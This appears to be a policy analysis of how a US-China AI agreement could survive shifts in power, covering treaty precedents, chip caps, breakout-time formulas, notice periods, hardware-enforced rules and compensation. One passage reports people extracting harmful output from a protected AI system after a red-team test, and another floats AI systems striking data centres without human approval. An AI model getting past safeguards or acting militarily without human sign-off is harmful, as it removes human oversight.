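China's growth therefore made a replacement harder to agree on, much as it had weakened American support for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But the breakdown of 2023 followed from the war in Ukraine, not from China's growth. The expiry date also mattered, since the parties had already used their only extension and would have had to negotiate a new agreement while relations were terrible. Astral Codex Ten cites two precedents for the risk that an AI deal falls apart if it goes on too long: the START treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years. The START treaties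 may have lasted longer largely because of deterrence. Each side could probably have doubled its deployed warheads by loading stored ones onto existing missiles and bombers, but that wouldn't have enabled it to disarm the other.

### Which clauses bought time

| Clause | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new battleships | Naval treaties | Held for 15 years, with few exceptions |
| Two years' notice | Naval treaties | Japan waited until the treaty expired before starting the *Yamato* |
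| Review conferences | Naval treaties | Succeeded in 1930, failed in 1936 |
| Escalator clause | 1936 naval treaty | Kept the parties together but did not restrain Japan |
| Staggered expiry | Iran deal | The United States left before the main limits ended |
| Snapback | Iran deal | Restored sanctions, but not limits or inspections |
| One extension | New START | Added five years, then left nothing to extend |

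The ban, the notice period and the extension gained the most time. The first two worked without a new bargain after the balance had shifted, and the extension needed only a short agreement to keep the existing terms. Review conferences needed a new bargain, and by 1936 the parties no longer wanted the same things. The snapback was a punishment, of little use once Iran had stopped expecting much benefit from the deal.

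Three cases can't support a general rule, though. States sign agreements when they expect them to last, so the most dangerous shifts may have prevented any agreement and left nothing to study. The three cases are also famous partly because they ended badly. Even if they were a random sample, three failures out of three would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate as low as 37%. And they aren't independent, since the United States was a party to all of them. These cases can show that a clause has worked or failed, but estimating how often it does requires statistical analysis of many more treaties.

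Chips also change much faster than warships did. The 1922 treaty let a navy lay a keel three years before the new battleship replaced an old one. With two years' notice and three years of construction, rivals had about five years' warning. In the running example, if State A gives two years' notice and keeps to the freeze until it ends, while the required computation falls threefold each year, then on the day it leaves A needs 54 days to break out and State B needs 120 days to respond. Centrifuges improve faster than battleships did, but Iran spent well over a decade developing machines several times as fast as its first ones. Ten years of threefold annual progress would cut the computation needed for a prohibited AI system by a factor of about 59,000.

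The civilian value of AI chips would make a cap on them even harder to sustain than these earlier limits. Battleships earned no revenue, so the naval limits saved governments money. Those limits lost political support when saving money stopped being the priority. Iran could buy reactor fuel from Russia and had little commercial need for its own centrifuges. AI chips earn their owners money, so companies and governments would have a reason to oppose a cap from the start, even if the balance between the parties never shifted.

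## Choosing duration, review and withdrawal clauses

An AI agreement needs a way to handle periods when its limits no longer suit both parties. It can expire, require new talks, adjust its limits automatically, or allow a party to stop observing them temporarily or permanently. Many treaties combine several of these options.

| Clause | Model wording | Protects against | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
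| Fixed term | This agreement ends after five years unless all parties extend it. | Being stuck with outdated terms | Parties get ready to race as the end approaches |
| Scheduled review | The parties shall review all limits every year. | Slow changes in the balance | The party that gains from the present terms stalls |
| Formula | Every cap falls each year in line with the computation a prohibited system requires. | Foreseeable change, such as better algorithms | The parties dispute the inputs, or one side bears most of the cuts |
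| Trigger | A party that reaches 4 million H100-equivalents shall stop adding chips. | Growth that comes sooner than expected | A party hides chips or refuses to stop |
| Escape clause | A party may exceed its cap by 5% for 90 days, under daily inspection, and must then retire twice the excess. | A temporary emergency at home | If it costs too little, parties use it all the time; if it costs too much, they leave instead |
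| Withdrawal | A party may leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its vital interests. | Being trapped in a dangerous agreement | The leaving party is exposed during the notice period, or invents a pretext |

A fixed term fits when nobody can predict how the technology will develop and both sides could accept a failure to renew. Reviews suit slow changes whose direction is unclear. If the parties can foresee a change and measure it, they can agree at signing on a formula or trigger that sets the response.

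The breakout calculation supplies a formula for caps:

cap = required work ÷ (response time + safety buffer − preparation time)

The prohibited system in the running example takes 868 million chip-days of work. With a response time of 120 days, a buffer of 60 and a preparation time of 30, the cap is 868 million ÷ (120 + 60 − 30), or 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Both states start below it, and State B, whose stock doubles every year, would reach it after two and a half years. If better algorithms cut the required work to a third, the cap falls to 1.9 million. State A would then have to switch off 2.1 million of its 4 million chips, while B could almost double its initial 1 million. Negotiators would fight over the formula at signing because the same rule would hurt A much more than B.

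A trigger at 4 million chips would stop B's growth after two years, when A still has a margin of 127 days. B might refuse to stop, but that would be an open breach while A could still respond. Without the trigger, B could lawfully keep growing until A had no protection left.

### What research on treaty design has found

Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, sees a limited term as a kind of insurance. States that can't predict who will gain from an agreement may refuse to sign a permanent one but accept one that lasts a few years, with a chance to renegotiate. *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) applies this idea to unpredictable changes in states' relative strength.

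Koremenos's main case is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota that also determined its voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. The parties settled the dispute by giving the agreement a limited term. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*).

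Koremenos also tested the theory on a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One team of coders judged how uncertain the parties' situation was and another recorded the clauses, so that neither judgement would influence the other. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty, and those were more likely to have an end date. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) reports that, in the whole sample, over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had an end date. *Contracting Around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) reports that states also choose limited terms more often when they are averse to risk and less often when such terms are burdensome.

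These data mostly show which clauses states choose, and are weaker evidence that the clauses make cooperation last. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that, besides uncertainty, the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate matters a lot to these choices.

The coffee case is encouraging because Brazil, the declining party, accepted smaller shares several times. But its share fell by only 8.4 percentage points over 21 years, while in the running example B's share of the two states' combined chips rises from 20% to 80% in four years.

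Escape clauses address a different problem, in which a government wants to keep an agreement but comes under sudden pressure at home. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Occasionally, an industry pushes hard for protection. Without an escape clause, a government that gives in has broken the agreement, and cooperation may end. The clause lets the government raise barriers temporarily and then return to the agreement, provided it visibly accepts a penalty, such as compensating its trading partners.

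In the model, a government follows the rules when the temptation to break them is smaller than the penalty for using the escape clause. If the temptation is larger, the government accepts the penalty and uses the clause, unless the penalty is greater than the value it places on future cooperation, in which case it leaves the agreement. The best penalty is therefore moderate. The international body only has to confirm that the government accepted the penalty and tell the other governments.

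Rosendorff and Milner support this with examples from trade law but do not test it statistically. The United States, Canada, the European Union and Australia, for instance, had early domestic escape clauses and became the main users of the international ones. Such clauses are less common outside trade. The average agreement in Koremenos's sample has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book.

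The idea transfers only partly to AI, because a training run can't be reversed the way a tariff can. If A used a 90-day escape from the training limits to start on the prohibited system, it would have only 127 days of work left when the 90 days ended, and its margin would be 7 days instead of 127. An escape clause should therefore allow extra chips for permitted work, such as running medical systems in an epidemic, but not suspend the training limits.

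### Does a renegotiation clause solve the commitment problem?

The declining party fears that its rival will demand better terms later, so a clause that invites the rival to do so every year is unlikely to ease that fear. But if the terms never change, the rising party will eventually do better by leaving.

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 a year to A and B together for five years. If either leaves, they race for the rest of the five years. The race wastes a fifth of the value, and they divide the remaining 80 a year in proportion to their strength when the race starts. A's share of that strength is 60% in the first year and falls by 10 percentage points each year. If A raced at once, it would get 48 a year, or 240 in total.

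A fixed 55–45 split lasts three years. In the fourth year, B has 70% of the strength and leaves, because a race would now bring it 56 a year instead of 45. A ends up with 213 in total, which is less than it would get by racing at the start, so it would rather do that.

If the agreement also has an annual review, each side gets what a race would bring it that year plus half of the 20 that the two save by not racing. B then never has a reason to leave. But A's yearly share falls from 58 to 26 and its total is 210, so it still prefers to race at once.

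| Case with annual reviews | A's total from the agreement | A's total from racing at once |
|---|---|---|
| A loses 10 points a year; a race wastes 20% | 210 | 240 |
| A is as likely to gain 10 points as to lose 10 each year; a race wastes 20% | 290 on average | 240 |
| A loses 10 points a year; a race wastes 40% | 220 | 180 |

Koremenos's insurance works in the middle case, where neither side knows who will need it. It stops working once both can see a trend, because A then knows that it will lose from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier article by Koremenos (2001), likewise treats renegotiation as a way to use what the parties learn about who gains from an agreement, so renegotiation is less helpful if they already know who gains.

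Reviews also work if a race would waste enough of the value. With this shift in strength, A prefers the agreement once that waste reaches about 29%. Governments that think a race could end in catastrophe might estimate much more waste, and reviews could then sustain an agreement through a large, predictable shift.

Reviews can't preserve an agreement if the parties' relative strength shifts too much between meetings. Suppose A's strength fell from 60% to 10% before the first review. B would then insist on 288 of the 400 available over the remaining four years. Even if B gave A all of the first year's 100, A could get at most 212, so it would race.

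How the review divides the gains matters too. In the original case, A would stay if it got slightly more than 80 in the first year and 58 in the second, with the same annual formula after that. The parties need a means of making such payments. In a model by Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, cooperation without side payments is generally inefficient. A review that may discuss only chip limits therefore leaves little room for a bargain.

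The effect of a failed review is just as important. If the old limits continue, the party that is growing under them can refuse to change them. If the agreement lapses, the party that would win a race can threaten to let it lapse. In the running example, B gains from continued limits as long as its stock is allowed to keep growing, and by the fourth year it might also gain from a lapse. Under a formula or trigger, the limits tighten unless both parties agree to relax them, so B could no longer gain just by waiting, though it could still leave.

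### Finke's five-year term and MIRI's open-ended draft

Finke studied how an AI agreement should end, a question that earlier proposals had mostly left aside. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties in the survey, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly set rules for how an unhappy party can leave.

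Finke grades seven possible bases for relaxing a limit on training computation by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave governments, and how well they have worked before. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but does not track whether AI has become safe. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, scores highest on accuracy but has little precedent.

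It is also hard to define. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected AI system, and no tester got harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. An agreement that relaxed its limits after the first test would have done so too early.

Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits for five years and setting up a new organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and be accepted by the parties. If the parties couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer,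 whose parties promised to study the problem before they knew which measures to take, although Finke would impose limits from the start.

The proposal handles uncertainty about safety well. It does less to address the balance between the parties, because the new organisation's conditions would not cover it. After five years in the running example, B has 32 million chips and a breakout time of 57 days, and A would have to ask B for an extension. Finke also points out that a known end date is a problem because companies that expect the agreement to lapse will prepare for it. If A's companies had everything ready on the last day, A's breakout time would be 217 days instead of 247.

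MIRI's draft has no end date. An international technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of computation can now achieve and whether the thresholds need to change. Scher and colleagues want these tests because some algorithmic progress may continue even under a research ban. The technical body could change the thresholds unless the governing council vetoed the change. Larger changes would need the council's consensus. A conference would review the agreement every three years.

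Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But consensus also lets one country block attempts to tighten it. According to MIRI's summary, the head of the technical body can change key thresholds immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change needs the council's approval. A country that benefited from the old threshold could then refuse to approve the change.

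An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave no single country this power. Under that draft, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 15-member council would try for 24 hours to reach consensus on such a change and, if that failed, decide by majority. The United States and China may be unwilling to let other countries outvote them on this. A two-country agreement could get a similar result by keeping an emergency cut in force until both agree to lift it.

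### The last safe date for a review

B's breakout time in the running example falls to 464, 247, 139 and 84 days over four years, and drops below A's 120-day response time early in the fourth. The exact date comes from

years until the margin reaches zero = ln(R ÷ (r − p)) ÷ ln(g)

where R is the length of B's training run at signing, r is A's response time, p is B's preparation time and g is the factor by which B's stock grows each year. With R = 868 days, r = 120, p = 30 and g = 2, the answer is 3.27 years, or about 39 months.

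If negotiations take a year, they have to start by month 27. With annual reviews, the last safe time to start is the review at the end of year two. Those talks would finish at the end of year three, when B's breakout time is 139 days and A has a margin of 19 days. If talks started a year later, B's breakout time would be 84 days when they finished, and A's margin would be minus 36 days.

Even the review at year two is barely early enough, because new limits take time to carry out. The annotated draft gives states 120 days to find their chips and move them into monitored sites. If new limits took as long to apply, and talks starting at year two lasted a full year, the limits would take effect about three weeks after A had lost its protection. Measurement error could leave even less time. If B had 40% more chips than A thought, every date would come about six months sooner, and the talks would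 have to start by month 21 even if new limits took effect immediately.

MIRI's first review conference would meet after three years, when A had about three months of protection left. Scher and colleagues say the interval may need to be shorter. Three years would also be too long in Gan's main example, where cooperation lasts about 19 months.

Algorithmic progress may make any review date too late. If the required computation falls threefold each year and B's stock doubles, A loses its protection after 15 months, so a year of talks about B's stock would have to start within three months of signing. B would lose its protection sooner, because A's breakout time drops below B's response time after less than ten months. A year of talks would then end too late even if it began on the day of signing. Under those assumptions, the agreement needs limits that tighten automatically from the first year.

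### How much notice a withdrawing state should give

Notice periods protect the party that stays by warning it that the limits are about to end, but they burden a party that leaves because it feels exposed.

Suppose A decides to leave at the end of year three, when B's breakout time is 139 days. If A has to give 12 months' notice, B could start a breakout the same day and finish more than seven months before A was free to add a chip. With four months' notice, A would be free 17 days before B finished. If A could prove that B was breaking out, A would have a strong case for ending its own obligations at once, but it might only have a suspicion. A 12-month notice period becomes longer than B's breakout time about 16 months after signing, while a four-month period does so only after about 39 months, when A's protection is running out anyway.

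Now suppose B leaves instead, at the end of year four. If B could start a breakout that day, it would take 84 days, too little time for A to respond. If B had to give 36 days' notice and couldn't start preparing or training until the notice period ended, A would have just enough warning. So at the end of year four, A needs a notice period of at least 36 days for B's departure and less than 84 days for its own.

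This range narrows as B grows. Once B's breakout time is less than about half of A's response time, no notice period protects A in both situations. A notice period fixed at signing is therefore likely to become wrong, so drafters should recalculate it whenever they recalculate the caps. The notice period also helps only if inspections continue until its last day, since a secret breakout comes with no notice.

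Finke chose a four-month notice period because a state outside the agreement might get enough chips to match the parties and start building a data centre, and the fastest such project so far took about four months. Roughly a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

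Leaving out a withdrawal clause would not make withdrawal impossible. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can still leave if all parties consent or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. It can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the rise of an outsider might qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, and a government that had a ten-year projection of its rival's chip stock when it signed would find that hard to argue.

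Under MIRI's draft, a state that withdraws would give 12 months' notice and spend that time giving up or disabling its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other states could still act against it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues found no close precedent for these terms. They also mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or hardware that stops working unless several countries keep renewing its licence. These could make leaving nearly pointless, but they would also let a rival disable useful computing in an unrelated dispute.

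Strict exit terms make an agreement harder to negotiate. A state that expects to grow stronger loses more by committing itself, as Meyer (2010) argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, so it will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier way out. A would have to offer B something in return for a long notice period. Drafters also should not try to rule out exit completely. In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the best agreement is less ambitious than it would be if nobody could leave, and it always allows some chance that a party will leave.

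### Signs that the terms are out of date

The clearest warning is a forecast that one side will lose its protection before the parties could negotiate and apply new limits. The inputs to that forecast come from different sources, and no single body should measure them all.

| Warning sign | Who should measure it |
|---|---|
| A party's chip stock is growing faster than the parties assumed at signing | The joint technical body, from chip registers and inspections |
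| Models trained within the limits can do what used to take far more computation | The joint technical body, through its own tests |
| Detecting and stopping a simulated breach takes longer than planned | Each government, in private |
| An outsider is buying chips or building large data centres | Both governments' intelligence agencies, which then compare results |
| Companies are reserving chips and electricity for the day the agreement ends | National regulators and inspectors |
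| Parties use escape clauses or emergency changes more and more often | The governing council |

Frequent counts reveal faster growth sooner. The annotated draft requires states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. A stock that doubles every year grows by 19% in a quarter. If B's first update showed 25% growth instead, and that rate continued, A would lose its protection after 2.5 years rather than 3.3. The last safe date to start talks would then move from month 27 to month 18. An annual count might reveal the faster growth only six months before month 18.

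Each government should keep its response time secret, because publishing it would tell a rival how fast a breakout had to be to succeed. But secrecy also lets a government exaggerate the number to get tighter limits on the other side. The agreement could use a standard figure, such as 120 days, and let each government check privately whether it is still realistic.

The parties will disagree about the other numbers too. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China everything the technical body learns, so that each could make its own estimate. An agreement could then use the median of the two countries' estimates and the technical body's. If country A put country B's breakout time at 150 days, B put it at 300 and the technical body put it at 220, the official figure would be 220, and A couldn't change it by claiming 100. This works only if neither country controls the technical body.

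A warning should also have a fixed consequence. For example, if the official forecast shows that less than 18 months of protection remain, the agreement could require talks to start within 30 days, without a vote. Otherwise the party that gains from delay can spend months disputing whether a meeting is necessary.

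## Slowing the shift or compensating for it

Review dates and notice periods help the parties react to a shift in power. Other terms would slow the shift or make the rising party's new strength hard to use. The rising party could also pay the declining one to stay in the agreement.

### Joint control of new chips

Plan A begins with the supply of new chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries would work in the factories and check where every new chip went. The blogger thinks this would be easy because something like it already exists.

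Slowing the shift also requires a limit on chip production, because knowing where chips go doesn't limit how many a state gets. In the running example, State B's stock doubles every year and State A loses its protection after 3.3 years. If a limit on factories held B's growth to 50% a year, A's protection would last 5.6 years, and at 25% it would last about ten. To verify the limit, inspectors would have to track wafers, memory and new machines as well as finished chips.

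A common speed limit would preserve the ratio between countries, but it would not stop breakout times from falling. In Plan A's scenario, countries hold economic growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The limit is meant to keep small differences in growth from compounding. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American one would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, according to Astral Codex Ten. But even if A and B both doubled their chips every year, so that A always had four times as many as B, B would still lose its protection after 15 months because A's breakout time would keep falling.

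### Why a rising party might accept a slower rise

The party that is gaining ground has the least reason to sign. One critic of Plan A doubts that China will fall behind. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. Even if that is true, greater American interest would not be enough, because both countries have to sign.

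B might agree for the sake of its own safety. At signing, A's breakout margin is only 127 days, so B has little time to spare if A cheats. Suppose A scraps half its chips and B agrees to stop at the same number, 2 million. Each state would then need 464 days to break out, and both margins would be 344 days. If the required computation falls threefold each year, B's protection would last 17 months instead of less than ten. Agreeing would also give A less reason to attack B's factories while they are still small.

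China would probably object that such a limit would end its drive for self-sufficiency in chips, and chipmakers everywhere would object to losing sales. The limit also does nothing about algorithms and fails if states outside the agreement build their own factories.

B's promise to stop adding chips protects A only for as long as B would need to reverse it. Suppose B has stopped at 2 million chips but keeps idle factories that could make 4 million a year. If B left the agreement and restarted them, A would lose its protection after a little over two and a half years, including nine months before the first new chips start work. If B had no such factories and needed three years to build them, A would have more than five and a half years. A ban on installing chipmaking machines therefore protects A for considerably longer than an order to leave them switched off.

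### Rules built into the chips

Hardware might make an agreement harder to break. In *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a second processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would check what the chip was doing and could stop it. It might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety tests. It would accept new rules only if every government on an agreed list had signed them cryptographically.

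This would address the commitment problem because B couldn't change the rules once it was stronger. In year four of the running example, B has 16 million chips and a breakout time of 84 days. If none of those chips could train the prohibited system, B would have to make new ones without the extra processor. Even with factories that could make 15 million a year, its breakout time would be about 475 days, or 422 if its original million chips were too old to have the processor. B could still leave the agreement, but A would have advance warning.

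Both governments would have to trust the design. China might refuse an American one, given the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also want inspectors in the factories and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, and would almost certainly find one if there were 10,000. This is more reassuring about a large training run, which needs many chips, than about theft, since one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model.

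The worst failure would be if one side found a flaw after the chips were in use. That side could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked, and could veto any change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement would probably be more stable if the chips only reported violations instead of preventing them. If one side cheated, the other could then respond at once with its own unrestricted chips. They make an exception for a world where a breach lasting a few hours could be decisive, which they considered implausible in 2025.

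Writing the rules is also difficult, because a chip can't always detect whether a computation is dangerous. The rules would need updating too, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set might expire after about three months unless a majority of the governments extended it. With only two governments, a majority means both, so a US-China agreement would have to specify what the chips do when the two governments can't agree.

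Aarne and Petrie also ask when two rivals would keep such an agreement. In their example, winning a race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping today's balance of power, and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning. A perceived risk of catastrophe of around 10% could be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. But they assume that the agreement preserves the present balance, which a declining party doubts. Suppose that party expects staying to be worth only 70% as much as today's balance, and losing a race to be worth nothing. Defecting first is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, so the perceived risk would have to be about 38% for it to stay.

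### Data centres that their owners would destroy

Plan A lets the United States and China keep building data centres but tries to make the build-up reversible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, says that if the deal broke down, the world should return to roughly where it was before. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep working.

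If the deal collapsed, the United States couldn't defend its data centres in Mongolia, so it would destroy them before China could capture them. China would do the same to its data centres in Canada. The plan favours this over having each side bomb the other's home territory. It also warns that if the sites were far from both countries, the two might fight over them or leave them intact.

Each country would also keep a reserve stock of chips that survives the collapse. In Forethought's figures for the plan, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. The reserves match the countries' shares from before the deal, 80% and 8%, so after the destruction the United States would have ten times as much computing power as China instead of less than twice as much.

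This removes most of what a rising party could gain by ending the deal, but it may tempt the declining party to end it instead. An American government that resented China's progress could restore its old lead by letting the deal collapse, though at an enormous cost to its own economy. Critics of the AI Futures Project's plan also warn that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' data centres.

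Reserves also restore only the balance in chips. Suppose A returns to 4 million chips and B to 1 million after three years in which the required computation fell threefold each year. B's breakout time would be 62 days, down from 898 at signing, and A's would be 38 days. To restore the original breakout times, A's reserve would have to shrink to about 150,000 chips and B's to about 37,000.

Inspectors would have to check the size of the reserves and confirm that the shutdown system and demolition charges still worked. The host countries might also object. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi quotes a commenter who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target for the United States, but thezvi thinks this is one of the easier problems if the money is good enough.

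A more basic complaint is that the plan has no formal procedure for settling disputes before destruction. In the scenario, when American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, their presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. Experts might argue for weeks about whether a training run is dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. The AI Futures Project member replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than none, and invited better proposals.

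### The dry tinder objection

Tom Davidson compares the chips that accumulate during a slowdown to dry tinder, because they would make a later race much faster. In Plan A, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Using the plan's own estimate of how much chips speed up a takeoff, Davidson calculates that if the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would go 25 times as fast as without the slowdown. If the deal broke down in 2040, it would go about 600 times as fast, so a year's progress might take a day.

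These figures are probably too high. A reader of Forethought's post points out that some research involves waiting for results, and extra chips don't shorten the wait. Suppose 30 days of a year-long explosion are spent waiting. The same explosion would then take about six weeks in 2033 and a month in 2040. That is much slower than Davidson's estimate but still far too fast for a rival that needs 120 days to respond.

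Plan A acknowledges the problem and gives two reasons for building the chips anyway. Inspectors can guard chips, whereas a secret project can copy any published algorithm. Extra computing power also lets companies use AI methods that are safer but less efficient. Plan A relies on the destruction of the new data centres to prevent a fast race.

That reply works only if the destruction is quick and certain. Davidson thinks that finding a violation could take days, by which time the explosion might be over. The violator could also copy its new AI elsewhere before losing its data centres. Above all, the other side might not carry out the destruction. Under nuclear deterrence, each country refrains from attacking because it fears retaliation. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres after an American breach, since China would lose its own. Both countries would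 also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy, or the violator could soon rebuild.

Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems might bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could wreck both economies. Strikes without human approval would also conflict with the November understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military operations.

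Davidson's main alternative is to freeze chips and factories first, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If this went badly, the parties could add chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built. But software progress leaks more easily, and smaller AI systems may reason in ways that people can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer, and he remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

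If the purpose is to protect breakout margins, his argument for starting with a chip freeze is convincing. Plan A's reply works reasonably well for an agreement that breaks down slowly and in public, but much less well for a sudden, secret breach. A freeze would still need strict limits on algorithmic progress, because such progress alone can erase both margins.

### Paying the party that loses ground

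Compensation has to reach the declining party before power shifts, in a form the payer can't take back. A promise to share AI profits in ten years fails this test, because by then the rising party will have little reason to pay.

Paying everything up front can fail too. In the earlier example with annual reviews, A expects 210 from the agreement and 240 from racing immediately. B could easily afford to pay the difference of 30. But if B paid it all in the first year, A would keep the money and then leave, because the remaining four years would be worth 160 to A if it raced and only 152 if it stayed. Spreading the payment over the first two years, as in that example, would keep A in the agreement. B would make the second payment because it would lose about 80 in a race.

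Money can also buy chips, so an agreement would have to stop A from spending the payments on a breakout. Access to the rising party's AI over the internet avoids that problem, but the rising party could cut it off in any dispute. Data centres on the recipient's soil, which Plan A offers to other countries, are harder for the rising party to take back but easier for the recipient to seize for a breakout.

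Aarne and Petrie describe a possible compromise in which a country could run its rival's best models privately on its own chips, with hardware that stopped it from copying the models or removing their safeguards. The rival couldn't withdraw the models later. This would meet both conditions if the parties shared the models early enough, but it depends on the same unproven hardware as the binding rules.

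### Sharing knowledge in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models a deal in which a leader shares technology with a laggard that stays out of the race. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts its own research, the race resumes. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both avoid the accidents that the laggard's experiments might have caused.

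Cash often works less well than shared knowledge in this model. If the leader only pays the laggard to stay out of the race, the gap grows until the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and the leader stops paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep to the deal. The laggard also keeps whatever it has already learned.

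When winning matters a lot and the everyday benefits of AI are moderately high, the deal works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, both sides cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader has too little to fear and stops sharing. If the everyday benefits are very high, the deal doesn't work at any gap. Stafford and Trager find that some deals survive even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided the final breakthrough is far away or accidents would do serious harm.

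Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade wouldn't accept the first American and Soviet draft, which offered them little in return. The final treaty promised them civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager think these countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough from one to accept the offer. The evidence is mixed, though, and some studies they cite find that countries receiving civilian help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

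The model only partly fits a US-China agreement, because in it the leader still builds the transformative AI and doesn't share its last discovery. A laggard that expected the leader to succeed soon, and feared what it would do with the AI, would have little reason to wait. Shared methods could also shorten breakout times. If A gave B a technique that halved the computation needed for the prohibited system, B's breakout time would fall from 898 days to 464, and A's would fall to 139 if it used the technique too. Plan A's open research could close the gap altogether. Davidson worries that this would leave China much better placed to win a race if the deal failed.

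Safety research is better to share because it does less to help a breakout. If each side promised to match the other's effort, the benefits would build gradually, and nobody could take back published results. In Gan's main example, verifying such a promise makes the agreement last more than six months longer. Auditors would have to distinguish safety work from work that also makes AI more capable, which is often hard. Matched research benefits both sides, so it does little to make up for one side's loss of power.

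### Matching the term to the shift

| Source of the shift | Term that best addresses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changing export rules | A cap on all the chips a party holds or rents | Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count |
| Growing domestic factories | Joint limits on production and chipmaking machines | The rising party has the least reason to agree |
| Chips wearing out | Replacement with equal computing capacity, after inspectors destroy the old chip | Capacity is hard to measure |
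| Chips piling up during a pause | A freeze on new chips, or chips whose rules only both parties can change | Companies lose revenue, or one side finds a flaw in the hardware |
| Better algorithms | Caps that fall automatically, with limits on research | Inspectors can't easily monitor research |
| A growing third state | Limits on its chip supply and an offer of membership | Every major supplier has to cooperate |
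| One party's expected loss of bargaining power | Payments in instalments before the shift | The recipient may use them to prepare a breakout |
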